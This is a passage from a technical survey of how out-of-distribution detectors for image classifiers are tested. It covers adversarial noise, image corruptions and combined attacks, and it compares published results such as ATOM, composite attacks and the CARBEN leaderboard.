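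The 99.95% is also weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who targets the Mahalanobis score. Fort attacked that score with a quarter of the budget and lowered the AUROC to 41.3%. This is only a rough comparison, because the two studies used different networks and datasets, and Fort altered unfamiliar images while Lorenz and colleagues altered familiar ones.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) compares the effects of noise aimed at the classifier and noise aimed at the detector on OSAD, a defence with added denoising layers. OSAD's developers had tested it only with noise aimed at the classifier. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 82.7% without noise, 81.3% under noise aimed at the classifier, and 54.4% under noise aimed at the detector. The classifier's accuracy was 41.9% under noise aimed at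 the classifier and 77.7% under noise aimed at the detector. Each kind of noise mostly harms its own target, so a detector can look robust just because it hasn't been tested with noise aimed at it.

An attacker can also target the classifier and the detector together. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) attacked their own detector this way in *TriScore*. TriScore combines an energy score with two signs of an unstable prediction: how close the classifier is to changing its answer, and how much its probabilities shift when the image is mirrored or cropped. The attack raises the classifier's error and lowers the TriScore, with a weight λ on lowering the score. It used a budget of 4/255 and 40 steps on 2,000 ImageNet images per network. The table shows the percentage of images that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted, at a 5% false alarm rate.

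| Network | λ = 0 (classifier only) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 14.8 |
| ViT | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 21.6 |

TriScore protects Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, quite well when the attack puts no weight on the detector (λ = 0), but with a little weight the attack succeeds almost every time. Too much weight wastes the noise budget, and at λ = 4 the attack's success rates are close to the classifiers' error rates without added noise, which were between 15% and 24%.

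Even the results for λ = 0 depend on the attack. Across ten standard classifier-aimed attacks on Swin-T, TriScore flagged only 6.8% of the altered images at the same false alarm rate. It still had the highest average AUROC of the 16 detectors compared under those attacks, between 62.1% and 72.0% depending on the network. Gursoy and Mansard claim robustness only against attackers who ignore the detector.

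### Four levels of testing

Lorenz and colleagues propose a ladder for such tests:

1. Use strong attacks, with settings that do not weaken them. FGSM alone is too weak.
2. Go beyond a small network on CIFAR-10, preferably to ImageNet.
3. Work out how the detector will counter the attack, including attackers who approximate the gradient where they cannot compute it exactly.
4. Try attacks adapted to the detector, or noise that turns unfamiliar images into apparently familiar ones.

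They want every new detector to go through at least level 1, even if its designers have other priorities. They include level 4 for completeness and don't consider it the ultimate goal for these detectors.

Level 1 testing takes little effort and is worth doing, because a failure shows that an attack can defeat the detector without targeting it. Passing is much weaker evidence, as TriScore's results on Swin-T show. Adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't fully solve this. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) averages results over five attacks and one condition without an attack, whereas earlier studies used one type of PGD. This covers more attacks, but the average can still hide an attack on which the detector performs very badly.

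### Earlier defences at a larger budget

By 2022 several groups had published detectors meant to withstand noise. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that the tests had been too easy, because some attacked only the classifier, some left the familiar images unchanged, and some used tiny perturbation budgets. One of these detectors, ALOE, trains on noisy versions of both familiar images and outliers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) reported in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* that it improved the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 58.4 points, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that the budget was only 1/255.

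They retrained the defences for a budget of 8/255 and attacked each detector end to end, through the network to the final score. They used 10 steps of PGD against the earlier methods, and 100 against their own detector, ATD, and against ATOM, which Chen and colleagues had trained on noisy outliers. The table shows AUROC in percent with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets. OpenMax is a recalibrated form of softmax, and HAT is a way of training classifiers on noisy images.

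| Detector | No noise | Noise on familiar | Noise on unfamiliar | Noise on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT with Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT with softmax | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| OSAD with OpenMax | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| ALOE with softmax | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| HAT with OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

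Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all the earlier defences do worse than guessing, which is true when both sets have noise (the last column). When only one set does, OSAD, ALOE and HAT all stay above 50%. Noise on both sets is a severe test because it pushes the two groups of scores towards each other and, as the researchers say, in effect doubles the budget. It also doesn't match the worst-case miss rate defined above, in which the familiar images stay clean. The third column is the relevant one for an attacker who only wants to get a new object past the detector, and the results there are still poor.

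ATOM's 44.7% in that column is puzzling because Chen and colleagues had measured 83.78% with the same budget, the same 100 steps and more restarts. The two tests share only some of their unfamiliar datasets, which may explain part of the gap, but neither paper establishes the cause. A robustness figure measured on one set of images can't be assumed to hold for another.

### Would anyone attack a camera this way?

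These tests assume that the attacker has a copy of the network and the detector, can alter individual pixels after the camera has recorded them, and has time to compute dozens of gradients per image. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving systems, argues that attacks adapted to a detector may not be feasible given the computation they need and the threats that a practical real-time system faces. The scenario is also questionable because someone who can rewrite every pixel of a mailbox picture could replace it with a picture of a real speed limit sign, which no detector of unfamiliar images would flag.

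Testing a detector with adversarial noise measures its margin of safety, whether or not an attacker exists. If no noise within 8/255 can get an image accepted, then sensor noise of that size can't either. This guarantee is useful, but a detector that fails against the worst noise may still work well under ordinary noise of the same size.

A simplified calculation shows how much more worst-case noise can move a detector's score than random noise. Suppose the score responds equally strongly to each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image, by *g* per unit of change. Worst-case noise shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction, so the score moves by 3,072 × ε × *g*. If each value's direction is random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × ε × *g*, or about 55 × ε × *g*. The worst case is about 55 times larger, and the ratio grows with the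 size of the image. A 99% miss rate under PGD therefore doesn't predict the miss rate on images from a grainy camera.

The attacker also may not need a copy of the exact system, because noise made for one model can work on another. The evidence is strongest when the models share a network. Gursoy and Mansard found that noise aimed at TriScore also got past softmax confidence, energy and three other scores on the same network at least 99% of the time. They also note that vision systems often reuse a trained network for new tasks. If that network is public, an attacker can prepare noise on a copy without knowing which score the detector uses.

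The noise transfers less reliably between different networks. In BROAD, the energy score on the ViT reversed under PGD noise computed for the ViT itself, but not under noise computed for the ResNet-50. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ATD with noise made for seven other detectors. Even with noise on both sets, its AUROC never fell below 86.5%, compared with 69.3% under noise made for ATD itself. They used one-step noise, and ATD was trained to be robust, so an ordinary detector might do worse. *RAID* (2025) found a similar pattern in detectors of AI-generated pictures, where noise made for one detector transferred mainly to others with a related architecture.

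The budget also covers only some of the changes that can fool a detector. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) tested three detectors trained to withstand L∞ noise and found them considerably vulnerable to affine changes, such as shifting, rotating or stretching the picture. Moving a picture sideways by a few pixels can change many colour values by far more than 8/255, which is outside the budget, even though a person would hardly notice the move.

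## How are corruption and adversarial noise combined?

A camera in a snowstorm can also have a noisy sensor, and an attacker who can add noise to a picture can blur it first. Separate tests for corruption and noise cover neither case. In *ATOM*, Chen and colleagues therefore include a combined attack, which corrupts an unfamiliar image and then adds adversarial noise to the result. For a picture of a mailbox, it works like this:

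1. Make 75 corrupted versions of the picture, using the 15 standard corruption types at five severities each.
2. Run the detector on all 75 and keep the version with the lowest unfamiliarity score.
3. Add random noise of at most 8/255 to that version, then take 40 gradient steps of 1/255 that push the score further down.
4. Compare the final score with the threshold, which still rejects 5% of clean familiar images.

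Stopping after step 2 gives the worst-of-75 corruption test. The detector misses the mailbox if the version it rates as most familiar scores below the threshold.

The adversarial noise limit of 8/255 per pixel is measured from the corrupted image, so changes made by the corruption, such as heavy snow, don't count toward it. The final image can therefore differ from the original by far more than that.

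The two stages need different access to the system. The first is a "black-box" attack because it needs only the detector's scores. (Someone who wanted only to get a corrupted mailbox accepted wouldn't even need the scores, since they could try all 75 versions and see whether the detector accepts one.) The second is "white-box" because it needs gradients, and therefore a copy of the network. Corrupting the image first also simplifies the second stage. The gradient steps start from the corrupted image, so the tester never has to compute a gradient through a corruption such as JPEG compression, whose rounding gives no useful gradient.

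For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues ran the test on six unfamiliar datasets containing 54,565 images in total, which produced about 4.1 million corrupted images. On one graphics card, the full set of tests took about four hours for most detectors and 20 hours for Mahalanobis distance.

### The worst of 75 versions

The miss rate for the worst of 75 versions can be far higher than the average, depending on how much the misses overlap. With a miss rate of 2% under each corruption and independent misses, it would be

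$$1 - 0.98^{75} \approx 78\%$$

In practice, misses are correlated. Fog at severity 4 looks much like fog at severity 5, so a detector that misses a picture at one severity is likely to miss it at the other. If the detector always missed a picture at all five severities of a corruption type or at none, and misses were independent across the 15 types, the chance of at least one miss per picture would be 1 − 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or about 26%.

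A worst-of-75 result also doesn't determine the average miss rate. If 60% of images get through in at least one version, the average could be as low as 0.8%, if each of those images gets through in exactly one version, or as high as 60%, if they all get through in every version.

The test applies only one corruption to a picture at a time, which makes it milder than real conditions, where corruptions can occur together. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of bad weather combined with a change in lens contrast. Testing every ordered pair of different corruption types, at every combination of severities, would take 5,250 versions of each picture instead of 75.

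### Passing both tests and failing the combination

Suppose the detector gives the clean mailbox picture an unfamiliarity score of 0.90 and rejects any picture that scores 0.50 or above. The worst corruption lowers the score by 0.25, to 0.65. Adversarial noise on the clean picture lowers it by 0.30, to 0.60. The detector rejects the mailbox in both tests. But if the two drops add up, the combined attack lowers the score to 0.35 and the detector accepts the mailbox.

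The detector started with a margin of 0.40, and neither change alone eliminated it. A miss rate records only whether the detector missed each image, so it doesn't show how little margin was left. If every unfamiliar image gave the same results as this mailbox, the miss rate would be 0% in both separate tests and 100% in the combined one.

Corruption and noise together don't have to lower the score by the sum of their separate effects. Corruption changes the picture to which the noise is added, and may make the detector more or less sensitive to noise. If noise could lower the corrupted mailbox's score by only 0.10, the final score would be 0.55 and the detector would still reject the mailbox.

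### Why the measured miss rate is a lower bound

This interaction also causes trouble for the search itself. Take another mailbox picture and just two of its corrupted versions:

| Version | Score after corruption | Further fall from noise | Final score | Decision at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Rejected |
| Blur | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Accepted |

The attack keeps the foggy version, because it has the lower score after the first stage, and then fails to get it past the detector. It never tries noise on the blurred version, which would have got through. A search like this is called greedy, since it makes the best choice at each stage without checking what the choice does to the next one. The true worst case looks for the best pair:

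$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\Big[\max_{c}\; \max_{\delta \in \Omega_\varepsilon(c(x))} \mathbf{1}\{S(c(x)+\delta) < \tau\}\Big]$$

Here *c* runs over the 75 corruptions, and the other symbols mean what they did for noise alone. This formula includes every image on which the greedy attack succeeds, but it will also include some on which the attack fails, so the measured miss rate is a lower bound.

A full search would run the noise stage from all 75 versions. That takes 3,000 gradient steps per image instead of 40, or about 164 million instead of 2.2 million across the six datasets. A tester without enough compute for this could run the noise stage from only the lowest-scoring versions, for example the lowest five.

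Results in the *ATOM* paper suggest that the greedy search overlooks some images that could fool the detector. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, adding corruption to the noise made the attack slightly weaker. The paper's own detector missed 52.76% of one collection of scene photographs under noise alone, but 50.33% under corruption and noise together. On another collection the rates were 52.48% and 51.94%. This doesn't quite prove that the search is at fault, because the 75 versions don't include the clean picture, which may sometimes be the best place to start. Either way, a simple remedy is to run the noise stage from the clean picture as well and count a miss if either attempt succeeds.

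Even a full search would give only a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate, because PGD can fail to find the most harmful noise. When PGD used 100 steps and five random starts, the combined miss rate of the paper's detector on CIFAR-10 rose from 38.89% to 42.86%.

The noise stage also doesn't always push on the detector's actual score. For softmax confidence and several other detectors, it maximises

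$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of class *i* and *K* is the number of classes. This quantity is smallest when all the classes are equally likely, so raising it usually makes the classifier more confident, but not always. Take ten classes. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the rest share the remainder equally, the value is about 6.1. If two have almost 0.5 each and the other eight have a millionth each, it is about 11.2. The attack prefers the second picture, although its softmax confidence is only 0.5 and a detector is more likely to reject it. This hardly matters for softmax confidence, which already missed every image under noise alone, but it could flatter a stronger detector.

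### Earlier combinations, aimed at classifiers

Researchers combined visible changes with adversarial noise before *ATOM*. Chen and colleagues cite Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), whose *Functional Adversarial Attacks* combines noise with a colour change. The colour change applies one function to the whole picture, so every pixel of a certain red becomes the same lighter red. Such a uniform change is less noticeable than separate changes to each pixel, so the attack can make it larger.

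Laidlaw and Feizi prove that the combination can produce images that neither change can produce alone. Their proof uses a greyscale image and a simple change of brightness. For example, suppose two pixels have values of 0.50 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise may change each pixel by up to 0.03, and the brightness change may multiply both by the same factor, between 0.9 and 1.1. Multiplying both by 0.9 and then adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.48 and 0.72. Noise alone can't produce this result, because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, which is over the 0.03 limit. Brightness alone can't either, because the first pixel is now 96% of its original value and the second is 90%, so no single factor gives both.

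In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the extra images helped the attacker. A classifier trained to withstand noise correctly classified 84.4% of clean images, 59.2% after the colour attack, 53.6% after noise of up to 8/255, and 22.0% after both.

Some of that fall would happen without combining the attacks, because an attacker could try each one separately on every picture and use whichever worked. The colour attack alone lowers the classifier's accuracy by 25.2 points and the noise alone by 30.8. Even if the two never fooled it on the same picture, trying both would leave it right on 28.4% of images. The combination leaves it right on only 22.0%, so at least 6.4% of images are classified correctly under each attack alone but wrongly under the two together. These are real cases of the margin example. By a measure of visual difference that tracks human judgement, the combined pictures didn't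 look much more altered, and for some settings they looked less altered.

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a genetic algorithm to choose the combination. Each attack is a sequence of steps, and each step modifies the image produced by the previous one. The algorithm keeps a population of sequences, recombines and mutates the better ones, and favours those that cause more errors with less computation. For visible changes, the available steps are 17 corruptions, a spatial attack that shifts or rotates the image, and a noise attack called SPSA.

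Mao and colleagues tested combined attacks on the two leading entries in a public contest to build a classifier that can't be tricked into confusing birds with bicycles. Both entries were nearly 100% accurate against corruptions, spatial changes and noise applied separately, but their accuracy fell to around zero when these were applied in sequence. Mao and colleagues conclude that the defences had overfitted to single attacks.

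The best sequence listed for visible changes applies full-strength fog twice and then adds SPSA noise of up to 16/255. SPSA doesn't need gradients, so an attacker could run the whole sequence with access only to the classifier's outputs. However, the search doesn't limit visible damage, and the classifier's error isn't much of a failure if two layers of fog also hide the object from a person.

Combining several kinds of noise within one budget barely strengthened the attack. On one noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the best such sequence reduced accuracy to 49.18%, compared with 49.25% for AutoAttack. The large drop on the contest entries came instead from combining different kinds of change.

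### Tuning each change and the order

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, do set limits on the visible changes. Their attack joins up to six changes to a picture and raises the classifier's error as far as these limits allow:

| Change | Limit |
|---|---|
| Hue | Any turn of the colour wheel |
| Saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 times the original |
| Brightness | Up to 0.2 darker or lighter, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
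| Contrast | 0.7 to 1.3 times the original |
| Rotation | Up to 10° either way |
| Noise | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

The worst-of-75 test applies each corruption at five fixed strengths. The combined attack instead tunes the strength by gradient steps, as PGD tunes noise, except that each of the first five changes has only one number to adjust.

A grid search that tries every combination of strengths would be slow, because ten values for each of the five visible changes give 100,000 combinations. A gradient search takes 250 steps if it runs ten steps from each of five starting points for each change. Hsiung and colleagues found that the gradient search also fooled the classifier more often than the grid search did.

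Hsiung and colleagues tune the changes one after another, while Laidlaw and Feizi tune all of theirs together. When Hsiung and colleagues tried joint tuning, the attack generally got weaker. On a noise-trained ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10, joint tuning of all six changes fooled the classifier on 72.0% of the images it had classified correctly. Tuning them in turn fooled it on about 96%, going by the accuracies in the paper. Both searches can reach the same sets of strengths, so the joint search must have missed better ones. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that adjusting so many numbers at once makes the search harder.

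The order of the changes also matters. For a pixel with a value of 0.50, adding 0.2 of brightness and then multiplying by a contrast of 0.7 gives 0.49, but applying the contrast first gives 0.55. Order matters for noise too, because applying the same contrast change after adding noise shrinks the noise by 30%.

With six changes there are 720 possible orders. To avoid trying them all, Hsiung and colleagues use a *scheduling matrix*, a six-by-six table of weights with one row for each place in the sequence and one column for each change. Every row and every column adds up to 1. A table for only two changes might start like this:

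| | Rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second place | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The program improves the order as follows:

1. **Blend.** Rotate one copy of the picture and add noise to another. Mix the two copies, 60% to 40%, as the first row says. Then do the same to the mixed picture with the weights in the second row.
2. **Adjust.** Compute how the classifier's error on the final blend would change with each weight, and raise the weights that increase the error.
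3. **Rescale.** Divide each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeat this 20 times until the rows and columns add up to 1 again.
4. **Choose.** Pick one change for each place so that the chosen weights are as large as possible. If the weights for rotation first and noise second have both risen to 0.8, the order is rotation, then noise.
5. **Attack.** Apply the changes to the original picture in that order and tune their strengths. If the classifier still gives the right label, go back to step 1, for up to five rounds.

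The search uses a blend because a gradient can measure the effect of changing a weight from 0.6 to 0.61, but not the effect of swapping two steps. An attacker wouldn't use the blended image itself, and the best blending weights may not correspond to the best real order. The learned order is therefore a good guess, and the search, like the one in *ATOM*, gives a lower bound on the damage an attack could do.

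The learned order raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet, compared with a random order that the program reshuffled between rounds. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 87.0% of clean images, 10.8% of images with all six changes in random order, and 3.7% with the changes in learned order. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 0.0% accuracy with either order.

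Hsiung and colleagues also paired noise with one visible change at a time. The table shows how often each pair fooled a noise-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, as a percentage of the images it had classified correctly.

| Visible change | Visible change, then noise | Noise, then visible change |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| Saturation | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| Rotation | 60.6 | 52.5 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 50.9 |
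| Contrast | 58.2 | 48.8 |

For all five, the attack worked better when the noise was added last. This is probably because the program then computes the noise for the exact picture the classifier receives, while a later rotation or change of contrast makes the noise less effective. These results are for a classifier, but they support applying corruption first and noise second, as Chen and colleagues do for detectors.

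### The CARBEN scores

The same group set up a public leaderboard for classifiers under combined attacks, described in *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022). Its web page lets visitors drag the image changes into a different order and see how the classifier's answer changes. The table shows the percent accuracy of the top three entries for each dataset when the leaderboard opened. GAT, the group's own method, trains a classifier on pictures altered by the combined attack. The other entries were trained on pictures with added noise.

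| Dataset | Classifier | Clean | Noise only (AutoAttack) | Five visible changes | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GAT, WideResNet-34 | 85.37 | 41.92 | 70.33 | 21.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise-trained WideResNet-34 | 85.64 | 56.85 | 22.21 | 6.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise-trained WideResNet-70 | 88.74 | 66.10 | 17.37 | 4.88 |
| ImageNet | GAT, ResNet-50 | 59.96 | 20.94 | 36.21 | 11.65 |
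| ImageNet | Noise-trained ResNet-50 | 62.42 | 28.94 | 8.95 | 3.13 |
| ImageNet | Noise-trained WideResNet-50 | 68.41 | 38.14 | 9.82 | 1.26 |

On both datasets, the ranking of the three classifiers by accuracy under noise is the exact reverse of their ranking under all six changes. Hsiung and colleagues also compared rankings of the ten best CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench, a leaderboard for adversarial noise. The rank correlation between AutoAttack and the combined attack was 0.16 with the five visible changes and 0.38 with all six, so a classifier's place on the noise leaderboard only weakly predicted how well it would do under a combination.

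These numbers support only tentative conclusions. GAT was trained on the attack that the leaderboard uses, so its first place is expected. Ten classifiers is a small sample, and these ten had all scored well against noise. Their noise scores therefore vary little, which tends to weaken a correlation. Still, the trade-off in the table is consistent with *TaFD* (2026), which argues that robustness to fine noise and robustness to large visible changes place conflicting demands on training.

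### Longer sequences

Hsiung and colleagues' attack uses each change once, but the attack in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) can repeat them. It uses the five visible changes without noise and divides each change's limit between its repeats, so two rotations may each turn the picture by up to 5°. A genetic algorithm searches for sequences that fool the classifier while changing the pixels as little as possible. For CIFAR-10, the resulting sequence was rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation and brightness.

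Against the VGG19 network, this sequence raised the success rate from 77.7% to 85.2% when both attacks could adjust the order of their changes. However, to make the comparison fair, Sun and colleagues gave the older attack only two gradient steps per change, while Hsiung and colleagues use ten. The result shows that longer sequences work better when computation is limited, but not that the full ten-step attack would have failed on the same images.

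Sun and colleagues think repeating a corruption helps mainly because each repeat starts from a new random strength, giving the search another chance to escape a poor starting point. To test this, they attacked a classifier with rotation alone, limiting the total rotation to 10°. The attack succeeded on 8.3% of images with one rotation, 8.7% with two and 9.7% with three.

The number of image changes available to combine also keeps growing. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that robustness tests still often use only one type of attack, and assembles 21 types, including fog, snow, JPEG damage and a kaleidoscope effect. These give 420 ordered pairs of different attacks, not counting longer sequences.

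Most of these searches have targeted classifiers. A tester could adapt Hsiung and colleagues' attack to target a detector by replacing the classifier's error with the unfamiliarity score and searching for changes that lower it, as long as the score has a usable gradient. The attack would then tune a corruption's strength continuously, whereas the test in *ATOM* chooses from only five settings.

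## What do combined attacks reveal that separate tests miss?

Chen and colleagues ran nine detectors through four tests: clean unfamiliar images, the worst of 75 corruptions, adversarial noise of up to 8/255, and corruption followed by noise. The table shows three of the nine. Outlier Exposure trains on clean outliers, ACET also trains on noisy ones, and ATOM, their own detector, trains on noisy versions of outliers that it finds hard to recognise. The figures are the percentage of unfamiliar images each detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets.

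| Familiar set | Detector | Clean | Corruption | Noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 3.7 | 56.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 12.3 | 66.9 | 74.5 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.7 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 49.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 50.9 | 99.5 | 76.3 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.3 | 93.2 | 38.7 | 93.4 |
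| SVHN | Outlier Exposure | 0.6 | 23.4 | 69.4 | 99.7 |
| SVHN | ACET | 0.5 | 17.0 | 29.3 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | ATOM | 0.07 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 96.3 |

On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure and ATOM look almost equally good on clean images, but noise alone distinguishes them. The combined attack adds nothing to what the noise test already shows about Outlier Exposure. The same is true of the six detectors left out of the table, which all missed at least 95% of noisy images on CIFAR-10. A combined test can reveal something new only about a detector that still rejects many images in both separate tests.

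The CIFAR-10 results for ACET and ATOM don't prove that corruption and noise interact. ATOM missed 38.9% of images under the combined attack, which is less than the 45.8% total of its miss rates under corruption alone and noise alone. The combined attack may have succeeded only on images that either corruption or noise could have got past the detector by itself.

### The jump on house numbers

On SVHN, by contrast, ATOM misses 5.5% of unfamiliar images under corruption and 7.0% under noise, but 96.3% under both. The two separate tests together account for at most 12.5% of the images, so at least 83.8% are images that ATOM misses only when corruption and noise are combined.

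The same sum works for each unfamiliar dataset:

| Unfamiliar images | Corruption | Noise | Sum | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-R (scenes, shrunk) | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 96.08 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 95.20 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2.31 | 5.60 | 7.91 | 98.74 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 2.14 | 7.39 | 9.53 | 98.51 |
| LSUN-C (scenes, cropped) | 16.71 | 0.00 | 16.71 | 97.85 |
| Textures | 11.31 | 28.81 | 40.12 | 91.61 |

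The difference is most extreme for LSUN-R, where the detector missed 13 of 10,000 images under corruption, 9 under noise, and 9,608 under both together. The separate tests also don't reliably show which images are risky under the combined attack. Textures had the most misses under noise and the second most under corruption, but the fewest under the combination.

Chen and colleagues repeated the noise test with 100 steps and five random starts, and ATOM's miss rate under noise rose only from 7.0% to 8.3%, which suggests that the original test was not too weak. The jump in misses under the combined attack also appears on a second network. On a WideResNet instead of the original DenseNet, ATOM missed 4.2% under corruption, 5.9% under noise and 95.5% under both. ACET shows the same pattern on SVHN, where its separate miss rates add up to 46.4% but its miss rate under the combined attack is 99.9%.

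Training ATOM on different outliers removed the jump. The version in the table was trained on 80 Million Tiny Images. Chen and colleagues trained another on small crops of ImageNet pictures, and it missed 7.0% under corruption, 0.1% under noise and 7.3% under both. The corruption test alone slightly favours the first version (5.5% against 7.0%), even though that version collapses under the combined attack. The noise test favours the second version, but a low miss rate under noise doesn't guarantee a low one under the combined attack. On LSUN-R, the first version missed 0.09% of noisy pictures and still collapsed when corruption was added.

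The miss rate also doesn't show how badly each detector fails. Under the combined attack on SVHN, Outlier Exposure has an AUROC of 1.3%, meaning it scores the attacked pictures as more familiar than nearly all real house numbers. ATOM's AUROC is 49.5%, so it scores them about the same as real ones. ATOM is still useless for detection here, but the attack shifted its scores less.

### When corruption does all the work

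With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, ATOM misses 93.2% of unfamiliar images under corruption alone and 93.4% when noise is added. The combined test therefore adds almost nothing to the corruption test. It would still correct the impression left by testing with noise alone, where ATOM misses only 38.7%, by far the best result of the nine detectors.

Noise added little even when the detector still caught many corrupted images, so a lack of images left to get through doesn't explain the tiny increase. On CIFAR-100, the ATOM version with ImageNet outliers missed 57.8% of corrupted images, and adding noise raised this to just 58.5%. Noise alone got 18.3% of images past that version. So the noise, or at least this search, must have been unable to get most of the images still rejected after corruption past the detector.

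### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates the images it gives one label from those it gives another. A detector has a similar boundary between the images it accepts and those it rejects. Corruption may move an image so close to such a boundary that a small amount of noise is enough to push it across.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how close a boundary must be, given how often random noise crosses it. They studied classifiers. Let *E* be the set of pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a picture *x* many times. If a share μ of the noisy copies falls in *E*, and the boundary is flat, then the distance from *x* to the nearest error is

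$$d(x, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and distance means straight-line (Euclidean) distance. For μ = 1%, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(μ) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away.

A noisy copy of a CIFAR image at this setting is typically 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original, about 24 times the distance of 0.23. Random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose every change to move the image towards the boundary. If the attacker changes all 3,072 colour values by equal amounts, about 1/255 per value is enough to move the image 0.23.

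Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that doesn't assume a flat boundary and is closer to a combined attack because it starts from the noisy picture. If a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies falls in *E*, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(μ) of *E*, whatever shape *E* has, and a flat boundary is the best case for the defender.

The theorem holds for any set of pictures, so *E* can also stand for the pictures that a detector accepts. If a detector wrongly accepts 1% of the noisy copies of a mailbox picture when σ is 0.1, then at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of a picture that it accepts. If it accepts only one copy in a million, at least half are still within 0.48. In that case, a tester who tried a thousand noisy copies would probably see no misses, even though a small further change in the right direction could get half of them accepted.

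### How far the explanation reaches

Ford and colleagues compared their flat-boundary formula with real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and its predictions were close for most test images. But some errors can be nearer to the image than the formula predicts. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a picture of a panda, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an "indri" error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

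The formula shows only that a jump like the one on SVHN is possible. Its input is the share of noisy copies of *one* picture that the detector accepts, while Chen and colleagues report the share of pictures that the detector accepts in at least one of 75 versions. The distances also don't match the noise budget exactly. A limit of 8/255 per value allows a change with a total length of up to 1.74, but an accepted picture only 0.23 away is out of reach if the difference is concentrated in a few pixels.

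The link is weaker for most of the 15 corruptions, which aren't random noise. Ford and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist adversarial noise did better than an ordinary one on the corruption benchmark as a whole, but worse on fog and contrast. At the strongest contrast change, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 86% for the ordinary classifier. They also describe a handwritten-digit classifier that resisted small adversarial changes but handled random noise no better.

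Besides reducing the margin, corruption may increase the effect of noise. ATOM trains on noise around uncorrupted outliers, so its score may be steady near clean pictures and much more sensitive near corrupted ones. Hsiung and colleagues give a similar example for a classifier trained against noise. The classifier can resist noise added to a picture of a warplane, but an attack that changes the picture's hue, saturation and rotation before adding noise easily fools it.

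A third possibility is that the noise search fails on clean pictures because the score is nearly flat there and gives the search no direction to follow. Corruption might then move the picture to a place where the search works. Random noise offers an easy check, because Ford and colleagues found that several defences that had only blocked the search in this way showed no improvement in random noise. ATOM does better than Outlier Exposure on corrupted images, which is mildly reassuring. But SOFL, which never trains on noise, did even better on SVHN (3.8%), so resistance to corruption is weak evidence here of resistance to noise.

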